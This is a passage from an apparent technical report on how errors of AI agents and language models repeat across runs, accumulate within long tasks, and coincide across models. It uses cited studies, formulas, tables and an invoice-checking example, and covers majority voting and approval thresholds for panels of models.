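The Princeton results and the programming experiment support the common complaint that agents are inconsistent. Other experiments suggest that errors repeat. The same system can be inconsistent and also repeat errors, because its results can vary widely both between runs of the same case (prediction variance) and between cases (data variance).

DeepSWE-preview, for example, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average run in the set-up it was trained for. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five runs but only 15.5 percent all five times, so it was inconsistent on 37 percent of tasks. On the other 63 percent, all five runs had the same result, usually failure. If every task had had the same chance of success, that would have happened on only 13 percent.

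The next table shows this comparison for four systems. The expected share follows from each system's accuracy if p is the same for every case.

| System and task | Accuracy | Runs | Unanimous if p were equal | Unanimous in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, software repairs | 34.4% | 5 | 13% | 63% |
| Devstral-2, software repairs | 63.5% | 5 | 11% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 69% | 10 | 2% | 56% |
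| Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated votes in 2020 | 85% | 5 | 44% | 99.6% |

The GPT-4o figures come from the set of questions on which Atil and colleagues found the model least stable. Even on that set, GPT-4o was right every time on 44 percent of the questions and wrong every time on 12 percent.

The spread of benchmark scores between runs gives a rough estimate of the intraclass correlation. If DeepSWE-preview had p = 0.344 on all 500 tasks, its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5. The prediction variance is then (1.5 / 2.1)², or about half of the total, which leaves an intraclass correlation of about 0.5. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for Devstral-2. A standard deviation estimated from ten scores is imprecise, so these values could be well off, but they agree with the high unanimity in the table.

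#### Software tasks of known length

A stricter comparison accounts for how hard each task looks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, rates software tasks by how long a human professional needs to do them, and has AI systems attempt each task several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They first used a simple statistical model that assumes the chance of success depends only on the AI system and the human time, and that every run is independent. The model predicted that an AI system's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60 percent of cases, but the actual figure was 83 percent.

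The excess can arise even if no run influences the next. Two tasks that both take a person an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for a particular AI system, so it solves one nearly every time and the other hardly ever. A model that gives both tasks the same success probability p will predict more mixed results than occur. The 83 percent figure is evidence that outcomes repeat, but it combines successes and failures, so it doesn't show how often errors in particular repeat.

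Nguyen and Fithian then fitted a second model that gives each task its own difficulty, the same for all AI systems. They still included a correlation between runs of the same system on the same task, because one number for difficulty and one for ability cannot fully describe how well a particular system does on a particular task. The correlation reduces the weight of tasks with many runs, since the additional runs mostly repeat the information from the first ones.

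#### Simulated votes

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* reports the experiment with the most repetition. It used survey records from the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, with between 1,978 and 5,141 voters per election. A language model received each voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and predicted which of the two main candidates the person had voted for. The temperature was 0.7, so the model's answers could vary between runs.

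Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the same candidate in all five runs for 99.3 to 99.6 percent of voters. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so for 84 to 90 percent. Claude's accuracy was only about 82 to 85 percent, so in 2020 it named the wrong candidate in all five runs for roughly 15 percent of voters. This pattern is close to System B's, and it is why a majority vote over the runs did not help.

Two features of the task push it towards that extreme. The model only chooses between two names, so small differences between runs have little chance to grow, unlike in a long programming task. Some errors are also unavoidable. If two people with identical profiles voted for different candidates, a model that always gives the same answer to the same profile must get one of them wrong. That error repeats on every run, but it comes from missing information, not faulty judgement by the model.

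### Causes that repetition cannot find

The firm can find the invoices that System B always misreads by running each invoice several times. To learn that handwriting is the reason, it also has to compare the failed invoices with the others, or change one feature of an invoice and see whether the result changes.

The voting experiment included a test of this kind. Claude underestimated the Democratic vote share among men and overestimated it among women. When the researchers left gender out of the 2020 profiles, the larger of the two errors fell from 10.7 to 6.2 percentage points. Leaving out education reduced the largest error for any education group from 10.9 to 3.9 points. Leaving out race, however, raised the average error across racial groups from 4.3 to 6.1 points. In all three cases, accuracy on individual voters changed by at most half a point.

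The fault may also lie in the test. If the answer key is wrong, a system that always gives the right answer will fail every run, just like one that can't do the task. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose when they dropped the faulty tasks, and the agents' stated confidence matched the results better. When a case fails on every run, it therefore makes sense to check the expected answer before blaming the system.

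#### Runs launched together

A temporary fault that spoils several runs in a row can also make a test misleading. Suppose a system reads every invoice correctly except when its connection to the supplier database fails, which happens for one minute in every ten. If the firm runs each invoice five times within the same minute, about 10 percent of invoices will fail all five times and the rest will succeed every time. These results would look exactly like System B's. But different invoices would fail a week later, so a clerk assigned to the original 100 would be checking the wrong ones.

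Errors within a run may share a cause. Atil and colleagues repeated the college mathematics questions 20 times with two models and found that the scores did not follow a bell curve. If errors on the 100 questions were independent, the scores should roughly follow one. Something like server load may therefore have affected many answers in the same run, but 20 scores are too few to be sure.

Spreading the runs out over time causes a different problem if the environment changes between them. GAIA agents search the live internet, so a page available in one run may be missing in the next. Users would experience the resulting variation too, but it doesn't come from the model's random sampling.

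A firm can check for both problems by running each invoice twice in quick succession and twice more on another day. If runs on the same day agree much more often than runs on different days, temporary conditions are causing some of the apparent clustering. If they agree equally often, the errors probably come from the invoices themselves.

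## Evidence on how errors fall within a single task

A firm that knows how often an agent completes short tasks may want to predict how often it will complete long ones. This is easy if the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, regardless of earlier mistakes. It is harder if that chance rises or falls as the task goes on, or if one mistake makes the next more likely.

### A constant chance of failure

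METR's software tasks provide data on this question because they vary widely in length, measured by the time a human needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate on these tasks. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far, and the stretch here is a minute of human working time. Success rates then fall in the same way as the amount of a radioactive substance:

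success rate on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

where h, the agent's half-life, is the length of task that it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. An agent that completes 90 percent of half-hour tasks would complete 81 percent of one-hour tasks, 66 percent of two-hour tasks and 43 percent of four-hour tasks. To reach 99 percent, the firm would have to limit it to tasks of about three minutes.

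The formula fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, completed half of the tasks that took people 59 minutes and 80 percent of those that took 15 minutes. A constant hazard rate would put the 80 percent mark at 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can end the attempt, and that agents rarely recover from a mistake. But he had not run a formal statistical comparison, and he noticed that the people in METR's tests did not follow the formula. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, from which the formula would predict about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20 percent.

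Hamilton (2026) made a more formal comparison, using a standard formula from survival analysis called the Weibull distribution. It adds a shape parameter, κ:

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Every AI system had a κ below 1, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and people had about 0.37. These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). If the rate falls, an agent that has got through the first part of a task without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

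The change matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the half-life. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, it would complete 89 percent of ten-minute tasks and 6 percent of four-hour tasks. With κ = 0.6, it would complete 79 percent and 20 percent. The firm could expect 90 percent success on tasks of up to nine minutes with a constant hazard rate, but only on tasks of less than three minutes with κ = 0.6.

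Hamilton also found that METR's two-parameter curve fitted about as well as the Weibull, with each fitting better for seven AI systems. But their predictions for short tasks differ widely. The longest task that an agent can complete 99 percent of the time is about 20 times shorter under the Weibull than under METR's curve, and Ord concluded that such estimates are deeply uncertain. A firm that needs 99 percent reliability should therefore test the agent on tasks of the length it will face, rather than extrapolate from the half-life.

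### Easy and hard tasks in one average

Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of tasks with different constant hazard rates produces the same falling curve, even if the rate doesn't fall within any task. For example, half of the firm's tasks might be easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half might be hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | One constant rate, starting from the same 73% |
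|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% | 53% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 8% |

The hazard rate never changes within a task, but the average falls much more slowly than it would if all tasks had the same rate. Nearly all the successes on two-hour tasks come from the easy half, where the hazard rate was lower from the first minute. An analyst who saw only the average column would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer as it goes on.

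Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less can come from tasks that all have constant hazard rates, and that METR's type of curve can too, unless it is too steep. Even a hazard rate that rises within every task can produce the same curve if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. In one simulation, tasks with constant rates and a wide range of difficulty gave an estimated κ of 0.53. Hamilton's values are therefore only lower limits on κ within a task. Testing more tasks once each would make the curve more precise but would not remove the ambiguity.

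### What a second run adds

Running each task twice can help, because an agent's two attempts face the same difficulty. If a task has a constant hazard rate, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on the one-hour version as once on a two-hour version, since both require two hours of work without failure. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for their average. In the example above, the agent would succeed twice on 36 percent of one-hour tasks, the same as its success rate on two-hour tasks.

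Zhao extends the argument to other values of κ. If z is the difficulty of a particular task, then

p = 2^(−z(t/h)^κ), and so p² = 2^(−z(2^(1/κ) × t/h)^κ)

An AI system is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a task as on a single run of a task 2^(1/κ) times as long. This factor is 2 if the hazard rate is constant, more than 2 if it falls and less than 2 if it rises. An analyst can measure the factor by comparing how often two runs of a task both succeed with the success rate of single runs at each task length.

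Zhao applied this to two overlapping releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks, and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model in the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the older release, the evidence pointed to a rising one. GPT-5's factor was 1.23 (95 percent interval 1.09 to 1.45) when calculated only from pairs of runs in different batches. Merlet Echavarría (2026) analyzed the same data and, as Zhao reports, found that requiring four successes in a row instead of one shortened the 50 percent task length by a factor of about 2.3 on average. A constant hazard rate would give a factor of 4.

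The newer release's results are less clear. Nine of its ten strongest models had intervals entirely below 2 when all pairs of runs counted. Only five of the ten had enough runs in different batches for the stricter comparison, and three of those five had intervals entirely below 2. When the analysis left out tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten models had intervals entirely below 2. Nobody has yet established why the source of the times makes such a difference.

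#### Assumptions that METR's data cannot test

The calculation assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Temporary faults that spoil several runs together would make the hazard rate appear to rise. Using runs from different batches removes the effect of faults that are limited to one batch, but not of those that last for days. The calculation also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that METR did not repeat some tasks more often for reasons related to their difficulty. The estimates also rely on METR's type of curve, which may not describe the true success rates.

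Mistakes in the human times could also distort the result. Ordinary measurement error would make the factor too large and hide a rising hazard rate. Other kinds of error would leave the factor unchanged.

The most important assumption is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data cannot confirm this because they contain no task at two lengths. Without that assumption, a factor below 2 may mean only that difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a human needs. For example, a two-hour programming job could need a cleverer idea than a one-hour job, and the agent might fail to find it in the first five minutes. Zhao proposes settling this by testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each.

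### Noise that builds up

Some tasks are easy to lengthen without changing the method, for example by using longer numbers in a sum or adding entries to a list. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used eight such tasks to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, usually with 200 prompts at each length and about 200,000 in total. The tasks included reversing a list, adding and multiplying numbers, and solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs.

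Their explanation starts from attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights each earlier token. To add two long numbers, the model needs only two digits and a carry at each step, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant digits. The resulting errors accumulate as the task gets longer. While the accumulated error is small, the model still picks the right digit because it has only a few to choose from. Once the error passes a threshold, the model outputs a wrong digit.

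This leads to a formula with two adjustable numbers, r for the noise per token and q for the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. With c for the length of the task, it is equivalent to

accuracy = probability that X is less than q / (r × c²)

where X follows the chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. For whole numbers q, that is the sum of the squares of q independent draws from a standard bell curve.

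The fitted values for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi are r = 0.000075 and q = 3. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy of 99.9 percent for the first 50 moves, 74 percent for 100 moves and 20 percent for 200. If every move carried the same independent risk, 99.9 percent at 50 moves would mean 99.8 percent at 100 and 99.5 percent at 200. Someone who tested the model only on short puzzles would therefore have almost no warning of its failures on long ones. Raju and Netrapalli tried a formula that assumes equal and independent errors at each token, but it did not fit their data well.

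Their own formula closely fit the results for nearly every combination of task and model. The puzzle prompt contained the full method, so the decline can't have happened because the model failed to discover it. Another experiment supports the role of attention. The prompt told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn the numbers into polynomials before multiplying them, which labels every digit with its position. Flash then became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

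The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and the formula did fit once the prompt prescribed a method. Their explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the smooth decline depends on the model using the same method at every length. A good fit also doesn't prove the mechanism, because a version in which the noise grows more slowly with length fitted the data about equally well. Raju and Netrapalli chose between the two versions based on which values of q were easier to interpret.

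The formula covers repetitive tasks with one correct answer and a small set of symbols, which excludes checking a contract or talking to a customer. A model can also do long sums by writing a short program rather than working through them itself. All three models date from 2025, so current ones may start to fail at much greater lengths.

Within that range, the theory's bell curve describes differences between inputs, not between runs on the same input. An accuracy of 74 percent at 100 moves could therefore mean that the model nearly always solves about three quarters of such puzzles and nearly always fails on the rest, much like System B. The prompts in the experiment were all distinct, so the results do not show whether the model would fail on the same puzzles again.

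### Mistakes that follow from mistakes

In long tasks, an early mistake may also lead to later ones. A language model can carry a wrong result forward, but it may also do worse simply because its input includes its earlier mistakes.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) tested this second effect with a task that required no planning. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. They scored each turn on whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not count again.

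Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation grew longer. To find out why, the team wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at the same late turn. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model made a new one. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Earlier errors also affected larger models, but models that reasoned at length before each answer were largely unaffected by them.

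This is stronger causal evidence than a fitted curve because the researchers changed the errors and kept the length the same. But it does not refute the theory of accumulating noise. Raju and Netrapalli counted a final answer as wrong if it contained any mistake, so further mistakes in it could not lower the score. Their theory is about why the first error occurs, while the artificial histories show how an error can affect later steps.

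The experiment suggests a simple precaution for an agent that handles invoices in one long conversation. When a check finds an error, the firm can start again with a clean record instead of having the agent continue with its mistake still in the conversation. This should matter less for current models that reason before they answer, but the firm can measure the difference by giving the agent the same invoice with a correct history and with a faulty one.

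### Checks that fail together

Agents in offices usually do varied work. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examined errors in such work, using a benchmark of 600 computer tasks in which the reports of other AI agents conflict with each other or with the evidence. In one task, the agent has to copy a liver enzyme reading into a report on a clinical trial, alert the safety monitor, and recognise that the high readings come from mislabelled patients rather than a toxic drug. Each of these is a separate check. Tasks have between 2 and 14 scored checks, and the agent passes a task only if it passes every required check.

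If checks failed independently, few agents would pass whole tasks. The results for three recent models were as follows.

| Model | Checks passed | Tasks passed if checks were independent | Tasks passed in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 13.8% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0% | 10.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2% | 10.2% | 24.5% |

All three passed more than twice as many tasks as they would have if their errors were independent, because their failures were concentrated in the other tasks. Lai and colleagues report systematic clustering in 12 of the 15 models they tested. More tasks had either no failed checks or at least four than would be expected from independent errors, and fewer had one to three. The other three models showed the same tendency.

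Some of this clustering could arise because tasks differ in difficulty. If every model finds one task hard and another easy, more checks will fail on the hard task even if they fail independently within it. To account for this, the team sorted the tasks into three groups by difficulty, which they judged for each model by how well the other models had done. Within each group, they then divided the rate at which checks failed together by the rate expected if checks failed independently. A value of 1 means no clustering, and the brackets contain 95 percent intervals.

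| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1.47 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| Easy third | 1.42 (1.12–1.85) | 2.10 (1.53–2.70) | 1.09 (0.79–1.40) |
| Middle third | 0.96 (0.88–1.04) | 1.37 (1.14–1.55) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) |
| Hard third | 1.01 (0.98–1.04) | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) | 1.03 (0.99–1.07) |

Shared difficulty explains much, but not all, of the clustering. Claude Opus 5's failures still clustered on easy and middling tasks, and GPT-6 Astra's did on easy ones. Lai and colleagues also count GPT-5.6 Sol among the models whose clustering survives the control for difficulty, although all three of its intervals include 1. On the hard tasks, values near 1 are weak evidence against clustering, because when 80 percent of checks fail, two checks can fail together at most 1.25 times as often as independence predicts.

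Lai and colleagues conclude that agents fail more through all-or-nothing misunderstandings than through isolated slips. Their case studies include both. On a task about a safety halt in a robotic warehouse, four models used all 20 permitted steps without writing anything and failed every check. On the clinical trial task, four other models copied the reading correctly and alerted the right person but wrongly identified the drug as the cause. Running out of steps also makes checks fail together, though it is not a misunderstanding. The control removes only the difficulty that models share, so a task that is hard only for Claude Opus 5 would still add to its clustering.

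Because errors cluster within a task, finding one gives the firm a reason to look for others. If a clerk finds a wrong date on an invoice record, the amount and the supplier are worth checking too, even if both seem plausible. The benchmark results don't show whether a model would get the same invoice wrong a second time, because each model attempted each task only once at a given setting.

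## Comparisons of errors across different models

A firm that cannot rely on one system's reading of an invoice can also run the invoice through a second system from another company. This is most useful when rerunning the first system doesn't help, as with the invoices that System B always misreads, because another product may read them correctly. The number of errors the second system catches depends on how often both systems misread the same invoice and how often they then give the same wrong amount.

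### How to measure shared errors

If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, both fail on a share (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) of cases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency, which counts the cases where both models are right or both are wrong:

expected share = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

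error consistency = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

Error consistency is 0 if the models' errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same cases. If poor scans were as hard for a second system as they are for System C, the two systems would be both right or both wrong on 88.5 percent of invoices. The expected figure for independent errors is 82 percent, so their error consistency would be 0.36.

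Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement, although a firm that compares the two amounts would notice the difference. The same-wrong-answer rate is the share of joint failures in which both models give the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues combine the two ideas in a measure called CAPA, which counts only identical answers as agreement and also uses the probabilities each model gives to the options. As with error consistency, a CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

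The next table shows why both rates matter. System C reads 1,000 invoices, the firm gets a second reading of each, and a clerk who is always right settles every disagreement.

| Second reading | Invoices sent to the clerk | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| System C again, always with the same wrong amount | 115 | 42 |
| Another system that struggles with the same scans, with the same wrong amount in 60% of joint failures | 132 | 25 |
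| Another 90% accurate system with independent errors, with the same wrong amount in 60% of joint failures | 184 | 6 |

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

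Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after controlling for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although no public information connects them.

The chance rates are low because they are calculated as if every wrong option were equally likely. If models chose independently but, when wrong, picked the three wrong options 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, they would still agree in 54 percent of joint failures. The 60 percent on Helm may therefore be due more to some wrong options being more plausible than to similarity between the models. The cause makes little difference to the firm, since comparing the models' answers misses a shared error either way.

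Goel and colleagues found the same link with accuracy in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models on both benchmarks. It rose only slightly on harder questions, so they do not think difficulty is the main explanation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

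#### Models that grade other models

Shared errors also distort tests in which one model marks another's answers. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it marks will accept the wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' data, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong.

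Goel and colleagues had nine models act as judges, marking other models' free-text answers to questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged the small model Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent. A firm that uses a model to judge its system's accuracy should therefore check that judge against answers marked by people.

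### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The models had no internet access, and their accuracy ranged from 57.7 percent for Command R to 90.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on only five. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. That figure may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, it is not directly comparable with the 60 percent on Helm, because a question that only one model missed would count as 100 percent, and two models guessing at random among the wrong options would average 67 percent.

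A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for Gemini alone. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting is useless here because the models share errors, and that the models collectively have the answers even though no vote recovers them.

The first conclusion rests on an unequal comparison, because the vote counted Command R equally with Gemini and the 15 models averaged only 74.6 percent accuracy. The vote improved on that average by nearly ten points and was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. It would be fairer to compare Gemini with a vote among the four models above 85 percent, or with a vote that weights each model by its accuracy on other questions. The models' errors are certainly not independent, since a majority vote of 15 models with these accuracies and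 independent errors would be about 98 percent accurate. But the experiment does not show that a well-chosen panel would be less accurate than the best model.

The 98.4 percent figure is even weaker evidence. If 15 models picked among four options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent of questions, so we can learn almost nothing from the figure about what the models know.

### Blind spots, hard questions and faulty keys

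When many models are marked wrong on the same question, they may have learned the same error, the question may be hard, or the answer key may be wrong. If the question is hard and has no tempting wrong option, the wrong answers should be spread across the options. The answers agree if the models have learned the same error, but they also agree if the key is wrong, because the capable models all give the correct answer. Only checking the key can distinguish these last two cases.

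*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that when models err on MMLU-Pro, they sometimes choose the same wrong answer and sometimes different ones. On 160 of its more than 12,000 questions, all 37 models tested were wrong. On some of these, hardly more models chose the most common wrong answer than would be expected from random choice, while on others all 37 chose it.

Manrique and colleagues examined their ten hardest questions by hand. Two depended on a government resolution that the models had not been given, and one on a court ruling too recent for their training data. Others were ambiguous, depended on a disputed doctrine or lacked the facts of the case. One contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Only two clearly showed a shared tendency to choose a concrete option over one such as "both" or "none of the above". Supplying the missing document or correcting the question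 would fix most of these failures, but a better model would not.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, treats shared difficulty and shared wrong answers as separate quantities. In his model, each question has a success probability p common to all M models, and a model that fails gives one particular tempting answer with probability s. All M models then agree on that wrong answer with probability

s^M × mean of (1 − p)^M

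Models can all fail on the same hard questions and still disagree with one another if they rarely give the same wrong answer. Four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer on none of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, 3 percent of graduate science questions and 14.3 percent of MMLU-Pro questions.

Liu attributes the last figure to the benchmark's ten options, which he says force wrong answers to coincide, but more options should make accidental agreement rarer. The panel's majority answer was right on only 46 percent of these questions, which is surprisingly low for models of this generation. Faults in the scoring or the answer key may therefore account for some of the agreement.

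### How many approvals to require

A panel of models can also vote to approve or reject a result, such as a payment amount. Requiring every model to approve stops more wrong payments but delays more correct ones. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied how many approvals to require when models' errors overlap. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding an arithmetic error in a worked solution, reviewing short programs, and telling true answers from popular misconceptions.

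They describe each vote by a hidden score:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

Both parts of a model's score follow a standard bell curve. The shared part is the same for every model on a given case, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. A model approves a case if its score falls below a cut-off that matches its usual approval rate. Good and bad cases have separate approval rates and separate values of ρ. For real panels, Li and Hai also let each pair of models have its own ρ.

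The typical correlation between the errors of open models from different families was about 0.6. On this scale, two models that are each 90 percent accurate would both fail on about 39 cases in 1,000, instead of the 10 expected if their errors were independent. Repeated samples from one model had a median correlation of 1, so the extra samples added almost no information.

Li and Hai estimated the approval rates and correlations from half of the cases and predicted each panel's losses on the other half. The predictions accounted for 97 percent of the variation in losses, compared with 84 percent if the calculation assumed independent errors. Their measure of loss is

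loss = share of good cases rejected + κ × share of bad cases accepted

where κ is the number of bad cases times the cost of accepting one, divided by the number of good cases times the cost of rejecting one. The higher κ is, the more approvals the panel should require.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 invoice amounts are wrong, and paying a wrong amount costs 36 times as much as holding up a correct one, so κ is 4. Three models each approve 90 percent of correct amounts and 20 percent of wrong ones. The table gives costs as multiples of the cost of holding up one correct invoice. In the "shared errors" columns, all three models give the same verdict on half of the wrong amounts.

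| Approvals required | Correct amounts held up | Wrong amounts paid, independent errors | Total cost | Wrong amounts paid, shared errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 25 | 10.4 | 400 | 15.2 | 572 |
| 3 of 3 | 244 | 0.8 | 273 | 10.4 | 618 |

The firm should require all three approvals if the models' errors are independent. If the models share errors, requiring a third approval stops too few wrong payments to justify the delays, and two are enough. When models err together more on bad cases than on good ones, nine approvals out of nine may even be weaker evidence that a case is good than eight out of nine.

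In the experiment, simple majorities had an average loss of 60.25 (multiplied by 100). Choosing the threshold by cost while assuming independent errors reduced the loss to 52.50, and allowing for shared errors reduced it to 50.77. Over four fifths of the gain came from taking costs into account, so a firm with few labelled cases can get most of the benefit without estimating any correlations.

The held-out cases came from the same four benchmarks, so the predictions may be less accurate on a firm's own work. The models also had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let 11 open models reason, the correlation on bad cases fell clearly on three of the four tasks. For the eight leading commercial models, they could measure the change on only two tasks and found no clear difference.

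### When disagreement is a useful alarm

Disagreement between models can reveal errors that one of them makes with full confidence. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) measured how improbable the words of one model's answer were according to a second model. On general knowledge questions, this score was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 59 percent for the first model's own uncertainty and 50 percent for chance. On a trivia benchmark, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better guide. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

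Whether other models help predict a model's errors depends on which ones are chosen. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), agreement with two large models from other families predicted the errors of Qwen2.5-7B better than 100 of its own samples did. A typical pair of other models gave no significant improvement, and for another small model, Phi-3-mini, even the two large models did not help. The most accurate models are not always the best choice. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* describes a medical question that a mixed panel averaging 72 percent accuracy answered correctly and a panel of GPT models averaging 81 percent answered incorrectly.

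Buying a model from a different company may help, but isn't guaranteed to. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels for recorded utterances varied much more between providers than within one. When three leading models from different providers labelled 825 utterances, accuracy fell as disagreement rose. But after accounting for capability, Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families.

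The firm can test candidate checkers on a few hundred of its own invoices that clerks have already read, counting how many of the first system's errors each checker flags and how many correct readings it flags needlessly. It also needs to check some invoices on which the models agree, because comparing their answers cannot reveal an error when both give the same wrong amount. In the earlier example with the poor scans, the two systems agree on 868 invoices and are wrong on 25 of them, so a random sample of 100 of the agreed invoices would contain about three errors.

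## Experiments that change one feature of the input

If most of the invoices a system misreads are handwritten, the handwriting may be the cause, but those invoices may also be crumpled or have unusual layouts. The firm can test whether handwriting is the cause by changing only that. A clerk types the same text in the same layout, and the system reads both versions. This is a paired design, because each case is compared with its own altered copy. Researchers have used it to test the effects of wording, numbers, length, layout and familiarity.

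### Counting the results that flip

The table shows three invented experiments in which a system reads 1,000 invoices twice.

| First and second result | New layout | New wording | System A, nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 860 | 860 | 810 |
| Right, wrong | 40 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong, right | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong, wrong | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| Accuracy, first and second | 90%, 87% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |

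Of the 1,000 invoices, 950 have the same result under both layouts, so the evidence of harm comes from the 50 that flip. If the layout made no difference, a flip would be equally likely in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 10 would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments. This is McNemar's test. If the firm had tried the two layouts on separate batches of 1,000 invoices, the margin of error on the three-point fall would have been about twice as large.

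The new wording leaves accuracy at 90 percent but changes the result on 80 invoices. To judge whether the wording caused those changes, the firm needs to know how often results change without it. Rerunning the invoices without changing the wording would change about 180 results with System A, 115 with System C and none with System B. The firm could attribute all 80 changes to the wording only with a system like B.

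The firm therefore needs to rerun the unaltered invoices as well, especially if it alters only the ones that the system misread. With System A, about 90 of 100 errors would disappear after a clerk typed out the invoices, even if typing made no difference.

### A hundred versions of one coding question

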